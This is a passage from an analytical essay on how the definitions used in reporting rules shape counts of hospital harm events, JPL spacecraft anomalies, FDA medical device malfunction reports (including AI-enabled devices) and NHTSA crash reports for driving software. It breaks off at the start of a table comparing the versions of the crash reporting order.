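(The rows add up to 63 percent because of rounding.) The three rows about the standard make up 24 percent of all events, the largest group. In these cases staff seem to have compared the event with what usually happens to patients, so a common injury did not look like a deviation. Staff reported only one of 17 events related to catheters, a frequent source of infection, but they reported every patient fall. Hospitals train their staff to report falls, and a fall happens at one recognizable moment.

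These answers suggest that telling staff which events to report would achieve more than a general appeal to report more. If staff had reported every event of the types they usually report, the capture rate would have risen from 14 to only 38 percent. Administrators at 34 hospitals told the inspector general that they wanted staff to report any instance of harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report, so each staff member applied their own definition.

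The reasons given are somewhat uncertain because administrators were guessing, about two years later, why other people had not filed a report. It is also more comfortable to say that staff did not know an event counted than that they could not be bothered to report it. The capture rate may be somewhat too low, since HHS OIG notes that hospitals could have lost records or withheld them for fear of liability.

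Severity made little difference to whether staff reported an event. They reported only two of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death, and reporting rates did not differ significantly between temporary harm and more serious harm. Classen and colleagues also found no sign that voluntary reports were better at picking up severe events. The 90 percent filing rate for injuries in the pump example looks high by comparison, although a pump that visibly injures someone is harder to overlook than an infection that develops slowly.

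### A capture rate with a definition of its own

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) concludes that hospitals often missed events because they "applied narrow definitions of harm". Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had not captured 49 percent of 266 harm events, and that the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16 percent. In 46 percent of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, and in 18 percent, recording that kind of event was not standard practice.

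That leaves 94 captured events, or 35 percent, compared with 14 percent in the earlier study. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) says that the change "suggests improvement", which may well be true, but the definition of "captured" also changed. The 2012 figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the later one includes other kinds of surveillance as well. According to Fierce Healthcare, 54 percent of the captured events were found through medical record reviews and 40 percent through real-time patient monitoring. Some unknown part of the rise therefore comes from counting more kinds of system, so it doesn't show that nurses or doctors have become more willing to report.

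Better detection in one system can also change the count in another. Once the FAA's computers could detect aircraft that flew too close together, pilots had a new reason to report to ASRS, because reporting might give them immunity. ASRS could then receive more reports even if neither its definition nor how people flew had changed. This makes it hard to test for a change in either by comparing reports from before and after automatic detection.

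HHS OIG found that hospitals had reported 12 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, not counting reports to patient safety organizations, which the law keeps confidential. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94, and they had reported five of those. They reported the other seven voluntarily. A regulator who relied on these reports would have missed most of the events that hospitals had recorded.

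Some of the missing reports involved a fairly precise rule. One hospital did not report an infection with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea, because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it. The inspector general's physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission, which made it reportable. A precise rule reduces disagreement only if people apply it to the right facts. Clear categories do not guarantee reporting either. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 study in which nursing homes had failed to report 43 percent of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization, although falls were the only kind of event that hospital staff always reported in the 2012 sample.

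The HHS inspector general recommended that two federal health agencies align their definitions of harm and create a common classification. Both agreed, but the inspector general lists the recommendation as unimplemented. One agency's next update is due in February 2027.

### Categories that decide who learns of an event

People can report an event and still leave it out of the count that matters. Researchers interviewed 86 staff at a teaching hospital, 36 of them in the pharmacy, and found that the category assigned to a medication error affected people's incentives to report it and the hospital's ability to learn from it. Some routines that helped the pharmacy learn also meant that less error data reached the rest of the hospital.

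Suppose a pharmacist sees that a doctor has ordered ten times the right dose and phones to have the order changed. If the pharmacy logs the call as an "intervention", the pharmacists can review it at the end of the month and warn each other about the drug, but the hospital's count of medication errors stays the same. A safety committee that looks only at that count may never find out that the ordering screen makes the mistake easy. Interviews at one hospital can show that this happens, but not how often.

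The European Association of Hospital Pharmacists (EAHP) describes a pilot project at a Swedish hospital whose reporting tool contained 756 reports labeled as medication errors. Pharmacists searched the free text of other reports and found 305 more, which raised the total by 40 percent. Staff had already reported all 305 events, so the gap came entirely from labeling. Anyone counting medication errors by label would have missed more than a quarter of those reported.

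### Spacecraft anomalies

The closest software counterpart to the hospital studies comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs robotic space missions. Its operators file an "Incident/Surprise/Anomaly" report whenever a system behaves in a way they didn't expect, and analysts later add what they found and what they did about it. In their 2004 paper *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski stress that such a report "is not a defect report". An operator can file one without knowing whether anything is broken.

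They examined 199 reports that JPL's projects had rated as critical, from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Two analysts classified each report separately and then resolved their differences. One of the things they recorded was what the engineers eventually fixed, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many reports would remain under narrower rules:

| Rule | Critical reports that remain |
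|---|---|
| The operator saw something unexpected | 199 |
| Same, but leave out reports that ended with nothing fixed | 172 |
| Engineers changed flight or ground software | 89 |
| Same, but leave out flight software changes that added a new requirement | About 75 |

A rule that counted only software changes would have dropped more than half of the reports, all of which the projects had considered critical. Lutz and Mikulski did not run this comparison. The last row is approximate because they say only that new requirements accounted for "roughly a third" of the 44 flight software cases.

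The most common fix, in 61 cases, was to a procedure or documentation. For 41 reports, engineers had to write a new procedure or update an old one. In another 17, a suitable procedure existed but the operators hadn't used it, usually because nobody had passed it on to them. A reporting system that accepted only software defects would have excluded these cases, although each revealed something about how to operate the spacecraft safely.

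The choice of standard matters for the new requirements, which engineers added so that the software could cope with rare events or failing hardware. On the strict reading of "defect", the software has none if its specification never mentioned the rare event. When hardware fails on a spacecraft on its way to another planet, nobody can replace the part, so engineers often change the software to compensate. Such an event would count as a software problem if events were classified by what engineers fixed, but as a hardware problem if they were classified by cause. Both counts would be accurate, but they would suggest opposite conclusions about whether the software was getting better.

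Of the 27 reports that ended with nothing fixed, eight described software that had behaved correctly but surprised the operator. Lutz and Mikulski call these reports false positives but argue that they are useful, because they show where operators misunderstand the system and can improve training. That seems right, particularly for missions that last for years while staff come and go. An operator who misreads correct behavior might send the wrong command.

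The study is limited to the most critical anomalies at a single organization. The number of reports per spacecraft ranged from eight to 61, and projects used the form somewhat differently, so the counts do not show which spacecraft was more reliable. The study also had no comparison group of operators who used a form headed "Defect Report". The table uses the completed analysis to show which reports a narrower rule would have excluded, but operators with such a form would have had to guess in advance whether an anomaly was a defect. Some would probably have guessed wrong and not reported a real defect.

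### The default value on a form

A later project at JPL shows how much can depend on one field in a database. Nikora and Galen Balcom used nearly 8,000 anomaly reports from 11 missions to estimate how often software anomalies occur, because JPL wanted a baseline for judging whether future software was more reliable. The average was about one anomaly per 10,000 hours for onboard software and one per 1,000 hours for ground software, and the frequency seemed to be rising from mission to mission.

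The analysis depended on a field that recorded the cause of each anomaly, with values such as hardware, software or procedural error. A member of one flight software team said that the field defaulted to "flight software" or "ground software", and that people might not have changed it even after an investigation found that software was not the cause. If so, the default caused the database to overcount software anomalies.

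Nikora and Balcom checked a subset of reports from one mission in detail and found the opposite error, an undercount of software anomalies. Nearly all the anomalies labeled as software did seem to be software, but so many with other labels also involved software that correcting the labels would have doubled the software count. The default value may still have inflated the count on other missions, since the team member's account concerned one mission and the detailed check covered only some of one mission's reports. A reader of the original database could not have known about either error. The apparent rise in frequency is also hard to interpret, because people may have filled in the field more carefully on some missions than on others.

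The researchers then trained a program on about 800 reports to recognize software anomalies from the text. It found at least 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged at most 20 percent of the other reports. Those rates can still produce an inaccurate count. Suppose 200 of 800 reports concern software. At the limits of those rates, the program would find 160 of them and wrongly add 120 of the other 600, for a total of 280, or 40 percent too many. An analyst who knows both rates can correct the count, provided the rates stay the same on missions the program was not trained on. Differences in how each mission's staff write their reports could easily change them.

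### Experiments on near misses

All of these studies start with events that someone has already judged harmful, mistaken or surprising. People may not judge a near miss that way, because they can see it as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who also worked on the airline study described earlier, tested this in experiments that kept the event nearly the same and varied its outcome or description.

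In an experiment published in 2008, participants read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had made some poor decisions, such as not investigating a possible design problem when time was short. Each participant read one of three versions, which differed only in the outcome. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the design problem caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of how it happened to be aligned with the sun. In the third, the spacecraft failed. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favorably as the one whose mission went well, and more favorably than the one who lost the spacecraft. In related work, people who knew about earlier near misses tended to choose a riskier option than people who didn't, apparently because they had come to see the danger as smaller.

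Later experiments, with Matthew Cronin, varied how people interpreted the near miss. The scenarios included preparing a house for a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. People with real experience of the hazards showed the same pattern. This is a problem for any reporting definition that relies on staff to recognize a near miss, because both descriptions can be true of the same event. When a pump freezes, for example, one nurse may think "the restart worked" and another "the patient went two minutes without the drug".

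Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues also found that people recognized near misses more readily when the organization's messages emphasized safety and the importance of the project. If a company starts sending such messages in the same month that it widens its definition of an anomaly, it won't be able to tell which change raised the number of reports.

The experiments establish cause better than any of the hospital or spacecraft studies, because participants were randomly assigned the version they read. They are less informative about workplaces. Participants had the relevant facts on a page, whereas an engineer may have to find the flaw in several days of logs before interpreting it. Most of the experiments also measured opinions and choices, and participants had no form to fill in and no manager who might resent the report. The effect on whether people file reports could be smaller than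 the experiments suggest, or larger if fear of blame gives people another reason to call the event a success.

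## Report databases: medical devices and the malfunction rule

If the nurse decides that the restart worked and moves on, US law does not require the hospital to report the frozen pump. The federal rule on device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803, requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but lets them choose whether to report harmless malfunctions. Manufacturers and importers must report some malfunctions, so unless the hospital volunteers a report, the FDA learns of the freeze only if someone tells the manufacturer and the manufacturer decides that it must be reported. A 2026 meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, found that about 45 percent of health professionals had come across an adverse event involving a device but only about 17 percent had ever reported one, though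 results varied widely between surveys.

### The rule and its terms

The text in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, current to June 2026, gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report once it has information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" one of two things:

1. A device it sells may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury.
2. A device it sells has malfunctioned, and a repeat of the malfunction, in that device or a similar one, "would be likely to" kill or seriously injure someone or play a part in doing so.

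The second test is the malfunction rule. According to the FDA's history of this part of the Code of Federal Regulations, malfunction reports became mandatory in December 1984, about six months before the first known overdose from the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation machine.

"Malfunction" covers any failure to meet performance specifications, which under the Code of Federal Regulations include every claim in a device's labeling. A device with more claims on its label can therefore malfunction in more ways. Warnings on the label reduce what counts as a malfunction. Under the FDA's guidance *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), a device has not malfunctioned if it stops working because someone attached a component listed as incompatible on the label. The company would have to report the event only if it may have led to a death or serious injury.

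The guidance similarly lets a company keep an event in its complaint files without reporting it if user error was the sole cause and nobody died or was seriously injured. For example, the company need not report that a nurse pressed "Power" instead of the neighboring "Start Infusion" key if someone noticed in time to prevent serious harm. In the same guidance, the FDA says that such errors often reflect problems with a device's interface or design.

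A "serious injury" is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical intervention to prevent such impairment or damage. Companies must report a serious injury even if the device only "may have been a factor", whether through its design, its labeling or the way someone used it. They must also report known complications, even those that the label warns about.

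"Reasonably suggests" covers facts, observations and opinions that would lead to a reasonable conclusion that a reportable event may have occurred. Under an older "per se" rule, a health professional's statement could oblige a company to report, but the FDA's *Attachment C*, a summary for the agency's investigators, notes that this requirement no longer exists. If a surgeon believes a device worked properly and a colleague in the same operating room believes it malfunctioned, the company weighs the two opinions and decides.

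The 30-day reporting period starts when any employee learns of the event, including people in sales, legal and repair. The company has only five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. That shorter period usually starts only when a technical manager or someone responsible for adverse event reports finds out, because the FDA does not expect salespeople to recognize such a risk.

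Most of the difficulty lies in the word "likely". A company does not have to estimate how probable it is that the malfunction will happen again, because the FDA presumes that it will. It estimates only the chance of serious harm given a recurrence:

P(death or serious injury | the malfunction recurs)

A freeze that happens once in a million infusions is therefore just as reportable as one that happens daily, if the consequences are the same. The FDA also reads "likely" more broadly than most people would. In 1995 it listed five conditions that each make a malfunction reportable. The first is that the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote". Most people wouldn't call a 2 percent chance of injury likely, but few patients would call it remote. The guidance gives no number for either word.

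Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again, and the company must report further cases. The presumption lasts until two years pass without another death or serious injury, or until the company shows with valid data that the chance of one is remote. A malfunction can still be dangerous after two years without an injury. If it seriously injures one patient in 100 and the company hears of 50 cases a year, the chance of no serious injury in two years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The FDA recommends, but does not require, that companies gather data to support a decision to stop reporting and send the agency a summary.

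### The frozen pump, step by step

Suppose a hospital engineer mentions the freeze to the manufacturer's repair technician on 3 March. If the details reasonably suggest a reportable malfunction, the company must report it by 2 April, even if the technician forgets to pass the message on until the end of March.

The company first asks whether the pump malfunctioned. It could argue that the pump stopped and sounded an alarm as designed when the software encountered an error. That argument is weak if a rate typed as 0010 caused the error, since the pump is meant to deliver drugs at the rate the nurse enters, and an awkward but understandable entry shouldn't stop it.

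Next the company checks for harm. The nurse restarted the pump in time, so there was no serious injury. But the FDA says that when a clinician steps in before a malfunctioning device can hurt the patient, the company must still report the malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

The company then has to judge what would happen if the malfunction recurred, and the answer depends on which patient it imagines. In an invented example, one infusion in 20 delivers a drug that the patient can't safely go without for a few minutes, and an interruption seriously injures one in 50 of those patients. The chance of serious injury from an interruption is then 1 in 1,000 for a patient chosen at random and 1 in 50 for a patient on a critical drug. An engineer who wants to avoid a report could choose the first figure and call the risk remote.

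Another of the 1995 conditions makes that harder, because it makes a malfunction reportable if the device fails to perform its essential function and this compromises treatment in a way that "could" cause or contribute to death or serious injury. A pump that stops pumping seems to meet this condition, whatever the exact probability of harm. On a fair reading, the company should report the freeze, even if it happened during an infusion of plain saline, because the same software runs the pumps that deliver heart drugs.

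Any member of a company's staff can apply the criteria and file a report, but FDA investigators expect a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer to make any decision not to report that requires medical judgment. The company keeps that person's reasons on file, and the FDA can inspect them.

The manufacturer can't close the case just because the hospital has kept the pump. Under the guidance, it should look at similar events and manufacturing records instead. But if it finds no fault and concludes that there was no malfunction, the record stays in its own files. Since 2 February 2026, those complaint files have come under a revised quality regulation that adopts the international standard ISO 13485, but the wording of the reporting test is the same as it was in 2021.

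### Wider rules: IEC 62304 and the EU

Inside the company, the software team uses a much wider definition. IEC 62304, the medical device software standard, defines "anomaly" about as broadly as the NIST glossary does. Anomalies from system testing and problems that emerge after release both go into a problem resolution process. Staff write a report on each problem, investigate it, assess whether it matters for safety, and look for trends. The process has no harm threshold, so a misspelled label on the settings screen goes in along with the freeze.

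The FDA sees part of this wider record before a device goes on sale, because it asks companies applying to market a device with software to list its unresolved anomalies and assess how each affects safety and effectiveness. Once the device is on sale, the malfunction rule applies. The agency may therefore learn of a minor flaw that testers found before the sale but not of a similar flaw that nurses find later.

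The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 distinguishes incidents from serious incidents. An "incident" is any malfunction or deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance. The definition also covers inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side effects, and use errors caused by ergonomic features. A "serious incident" is one that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. Manufacturers report serious incidents individually, but they report other incidents only as a trend, when these become significantly more frequent or severe.

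The EU threshold is lower in two respects. "Might" is an easier test to meet than "likely", although the FDA's "not remote" narrows the gap, and the deterioration in health can be temporary. The EU also treats a confusing design differently, as the table shows for events in which nobody was hurt:

| Event | IEC 62304 | US malfunction rule | EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump freezes while delivering a heart drug | Record and investigate | Report | Report as a serious incident |
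| Pump freezes while delivering saline | Record and investigate | Probably report, since the next patient may need the drug | Probably report, for the same reason |
| Nurse presses "Power" instead of "Start Infusion" | Record if the company treats it as a software problem | No report if user error was the only cause | Report if the layout caused the error and serious harm might have followed |
| Misspelled label that cannot mislead anyone | Record and investigate | No report | No individual report |

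The third row matters most for learning because, under the US rule, the regulator may not hear about a badly placed key until it has contributed to a serious injury.

### What the public database contains

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined the initial reports that manufacturers submitted between September 2019 and December 2022. Physician's Weekly gives the totals, which cover 3,028 manufacturers:

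| Type of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 64.7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 35.0% |
| Death | 13,587 | 0.3% |

A rule limited to deaths and serious injuries would have excluded almost two-thirds of these reports. But there are still fewer than two malfunction reports for every injury report. That ratio is low if dangerous malfunctions usually end without injury, and most such malfunctions may never reach the database. The ratio can't be used to estimate how many are missing, because many injury reports involve no malfunction. An implant, for example, can cause a complication while working as designed.

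The FDA tells companies to mark only one type of event on the report form, so they record a malfunction that killed someone as a death. "Malfunction" in the database therefore means a malfunction with no known serious injury. The number of reports differs from the number of events. If any of three devices might have caused one injury, the manufacturer files three reports. If a journal article describes 50 events and the manufacturer can't get details of each, the FDA may accept one report for all of them. The database also includes events abroad if the device or a similar one is on the US market.

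Companies do not always choose the right category. The Everhart study, as MedTech Dive describes it, notes that reports often classify patient deaths as injuries or malfunctions. An analyst who counts deaths by category will miss these cases.

Manufacturers also submit some reports late. They submitted 71.0 percent within 30 days, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Another 4.5 percent arrived between one and six months after the company learned of the event, 9.1 percent (over 400,000 reports) arrived later than that, and about 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, so the figures reflect a few companies more than the industry. HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* lists hospital infusion pumps among the devices with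 many late reports.

The true delays could be longer. Everhart and colleagues measured lateness from the date the manufacturer was notified, which the manufacturer enters on the form. If a repair technician hears of a freeze in March and the complaints department logs it in June, a report filed the same week can appear to be on time.

For about two decades, the public could not see a large part of the record. Under a program called alternative summary reporting, the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of well-understood problems to an internal database. Kaiser Health News revealed the program's scale in 2019. In 2016, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the internal one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon searching the public database would have seen less than 1 percent of the total because of where reports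 were sent, not because of how a malfunction was defined or how the staplers behaved. The FDA ended the program and in June 2019 released about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999.

A newer program also uses summaries but makes them public. Since 2018, manufacturers of eligible devices have been able to group similar malfunctions into a quarterly summary that states how many events it covers. Deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports. Grouping saves work for the company and the FDA, and loses little information if the events are alike. But it makes raw totals harder to compare, because 40 freezes in one summary count as a single entry, while 40 injuries need 40 entries. If a company starts to use summaries, its number of malfunction reports will fall sharply even if its pumps freeze as often as before.

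### AI-enabled devices

Very few reports are filed under the codes for software that is a medical device by itself. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 such reports between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. The total doesn't measure how often medical software fails, because a freeze in a pump's software is filed under the code for pumps. AI-enabled devices, which use machine learning for tasks such as reading scans or classifying heart rhythms, include both standalone software and machines with software inside.

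In 2023, researchers in Australia published an analysis of 266 such reports from 2015 to October 2021, involving 25 devices. They used the written accounts to classify the consequences and identify the main problem in each event. Two-thirds of the events were hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances, 16 percent caused harm, and 4 percent were near misses in which someone intervened. Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 82 percent of the events. Most of these problems were mechanical, such as a scanner arm that moved without a command. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 25 events were mainly due to an error in the algorithm.

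The researchers found harm in 43 events, while the official FDA fields recorded 25 injuries and one death. Much of the difference probably comes from the researchers' lower threshold for harm. More than half of the harmful events involved extra exposure to X-rays, such as from a repeated scan, and the FDA would not normally count that as a serious injury.

They also found that problems with how people used a device were four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself (10 of 18 events, compared with 33 of 248). The reporting definition may partly explain this. Companies don't have to report a harmless event that results solely from user error, so harmless use problems should be scarce in the database however common they are in hospitals. The finding is a reason to take use problems seriously, but the ratio doesn't measure the risk to patients.

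Several of these use problems involved a home heart monitor. Five people received the result "normal sinus rhythm" while having a heart attack, and one of them delayed seeking care because of it. The manufacturer blamed user error because the label said that the monitor detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks. The monitor met its specification, but it failed by the standard of what a frightened person would take "normal" to mean. The US rule requires a report if the result may have contributed to a serious injury, but the company can treat the event as unreportable if the person calls an ambulance anyway and comes to no extra harm.

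Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, assembled a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to 823 AI-enabled devices. Companies had classified 91 percent of them as malfunctions, compared with 77 percent for other devices. A system that identifies microbes from patients' samples accounted for 319 reports, nearly all of them malfunctions, and without it the malfunction share falls to 87 percent. A blood glucose monitor produced another 275. (Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices produced over 98 percent of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product codes add up to 82 percent.)

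The microbe system illustrates why a harmful AI error may be reported as a malfunction. If it names the wrong bacterium, a doctor may prescribe the wrong antibiotic, and the patient may get worse days later on another ward. The laboratory that notices the misidentification may never learn that the patient was harmed. Babic and colleagues say it is hard to tell from the reports how severe the events were or whether the AI was responsible. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32 percent lacked its date, compared with 22 percent for devices in general.

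Babic and colleagues also argue that companies put events in the wrong categories. They are right about the two reports marked as deaths, which involved users of the glucose monitor whose deaths, according to the reports, had no apparent connection with it. Their other main example is less convincing. A heart analysis found no problem in a patient who later developed severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment, and the company traced the false result to an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" inaccurate because the software was not at fault. But the rule covers injuries in which the device may have been a factor, and it lists user error among the ways a device can contribute. The company seems to have been right to report an injury, even if the category doesn't show how well the algorithm works.

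Other researchers have had similar trouble identifying the AI's role in the reports. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. A quarter were potentially related to AI, and another 34.5 percent contained too little information to tell. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 devices, about 5 percent of those it examined. This doesn't show that the other 95 percent worked well, because the database doesn't record how often doctors use a device, and a product that few hospitals have bought will generate few reports.

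### Errors that no single case reveals

A wrong prediction may not be visibly wrong the way a frozen screen is. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates an 80 percent chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. If the estimate is sound, this should happen to 20 of every 100 such patients, so one case doesn't show a malfunction. If the device gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. Someone has to combine the 100 results to see this, but the reporting system collects events one at a time.

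They discuss three kinds of problem that share this feature. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the outcome, as may happen when a hospital uses a tool in a population where the same signs point to different illnesses. Covariate shift is a change in the patients themselves, for example when a tool trained on younger, obese men meets older, thinner ones. Algorithmic instability means that patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get very different results. A stable algorithm f satisfies a condition of the form

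distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ L × distance between x and y

for patients x and y and some fixed number L, so that a small difference between patients can make only a limited difference to the output. A skin cancer detector that reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin could break this condition and raise more false alarms for paler patients. This is also one way in which bias against a group can arise.

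Babic and colleagues conclude that the usual concept of a malfunction fits these problems badly, but the legal definition fits better than they suggest. If a label claims that a device detects 90 percent of cancers and drift lowers the figure to 80 percent, the device no longer meets a performance specification, and that failure is a malfunction under the definition. The FDA also accepts that a diagnostic device can contribute to an injury indirectly, as it plainly can by missing cancers. A company that knew about the drop would have a hard time justifying a decision not to report it.

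But the company may never learn of the drift. At a hospital where ten patients a year have the cancer, the device should miss one of them on average when it works as labeled, and two after the drift. Even a device that works as labeled will miss two or more in about 26 percent of years, so two missed cancers give the hospital little reason to complain. Each miss is also within the labeled error rate. In the reporting formula, drift lowers d, the share of anomalies that someone notices, more than it lowers c. A broader definition of malfunction would not help much unless someone also had to compare the device's results with what later happened to patients.

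Biased results are also hard to count as malfunctions when the label gives one accuracy figure for all patients, because a device can meet that figure while performing poorly for a minority. The device would still meet its written specification. To treat the bias as a malfunction, a company would have to accept that "perform as intended" includes performing acceptably for each group, and the rule doesn't settle whether it does.

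Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use. This would warn the agency before anyone is harmed, but a company can only report changes it knows about, and it may not know when a hospital's patients change. They also point to a kind of failure that these reports would miss. Doctors may ignore a triage tool they find useless, and few people would think to report that as a malfunction.

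### Whether the rule gives enough warning

The FDA defends malfunction reports by saying that they represent "potential" deaths or serious injuries and let the agency act before real ones occur. The rule covers these precursors but not every anomaly in a company's software tracker, since a report of a freeze would then be hard to find among reports of misspelled labels. According to the Everhart study, quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory*, reports in the database are the most common source for the agency's device safety communications. The rule also removes one reason not to report, because a company can file a report without admitting that its device caused the event.

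Critics who accept all this can still object that manufacturers apply the test themselves. Manufacturers submit more than 95 percent of the reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*), and each judges how dangerous its own product would be if the malfunction recurred. The manufacturer has the best technical information but the strongest interest in a low estimate. Its estimate also depends on past injuries, which it may not have heard about. Inspectors can review a decision not to report, but other hospitals and outside researchers can't, because the event never enters the database. The late reports show that some companies fail to meet even the deadline, which requires no judgment. The public data can't show how often companies misjudge "likely", because the events they wrongly leave out aren't in it.

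Recalls offer an indirect check. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI-enabled devices authorized up to August 2024 and searched for problems in both the FDA database and safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices:

| Where the researchers found a problem | Devices | Recalled |
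|---|---|---|
| FDA database and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| FDA database only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had any report in the FDA database, and 22 had no record in either source. Some of this may be good news, because a company that finds a flaw in its own tests and recalls the device before it fails in use has nothing to report. The researchers also matched records by company and device name, so they could have missed some. They counted any reports that came after the recall too, so fewer than 14 devices may have had a report early enough to serve as a warning.

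Among the recalled devices with a recorded problem, usage problems were the most common, affecting 12 devices. Ren and colleagues estimate that devices with usage problems had about three times the risk of recall, though the 95 percent interval runs from just under one to more than ten. These are the problems that a US manufacturer may leave unreported when nobody was seriously hurt. In a separate study of 950 AI-enabled devices, diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause of recalls, according to MedTech Dive, whereas most of the reports the Australian researchers read involved moving scanner arms and other hardware faults.

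BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial, published with the Everhart study, that calls for active surveillance based on data from routine care. Analysts would look for bad outcomes in patients' records without waiting for a manufacturer to decide that an event was reportable. That could reveal a cancer detector whose accuracy had drifted, if the records showed which patients it had assessed. It would be less useful for the frozen pump, because a two-minute interruption that harms nobody may not appear in a patient's record.

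## Before-and-after counts: vehicle software and changes in crash reporting rules

A car crash usually leaves physical damage, whereas a two-minute pump interruption may leave nothing in a patient's record. Crash reports are also useful for studying definitions because the reporting rule changed on known dates while mostly the same companies went on reporting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, made these changes to its rule for crashes that involve driving software. In principle, anyone can compare the counts before and after each change, but this is difficult because the companies were putting many more of these cars on the road at the same time.

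### What counts as a crash

NHTSA first issued its crash reporting rule, the Standing General Order, in June 2021. The order applies to about 100 named companies and covers two kinds of software. Driver assistance at "Level 2" of the industry's automation scale, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to keep watching the road. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in a robotaxi, does all of the driving, at least under some conditions.

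Under the order, a crash is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A company's car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and someone alleges that this made two other cars collide. Fault doesn't matter either, so a crash in which a truck runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light still counts. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, calls the definition "broad and objective" and explains that the agency wanted to limit companies' "subjective judgment calls". A car company mostly has to establish that an impact occurred, whereas a pump maker has to estimate how likely a freeze is to injure the next patient.

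A crash counts only if the software was on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. At 60 miles an hour a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds, so the rule includes crashes in which the driver took over well before the impact. NHTSA defends the 30 seconds as an allowance for the handoff between software and driver, and for possible confusion about which is in control. The carmakers' association, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), wants five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation. A five-second window would exclude a crash in which the driver switched the system off ten seconds before hitting a barrier, even if the system had steered the car into the wrong lane.

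"Notice" is just as broad. A company has notice once it receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, that would meet the definition if true, and it can't wait to verify the facts. But the duty to report begins only when the company receives that information, and some companies get far more data from their cars than others. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (Consumer Reports, 2026) describes two fatal crashes that involved Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that program to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later, when federal accident investigators contacted it.

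Consumer Reports wants companies that can receive crash data from their cars to have a duty to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that it already covers information from "any" source. That addresses a company that ignores a news story, but not one that never set up its cars to send the data. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than a competitor simply because it hears about more of them. In the reporting formula, telemetry raises d, the share of events that someone notices, but the order gives companies no reason to raise it.

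### Three versions of the rule

The harm threshold and the deadlines have changed more than the definition of a crash. The table compares the first (2021), second (2023) and third (2025) amended versions of NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01*. The third took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Event | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
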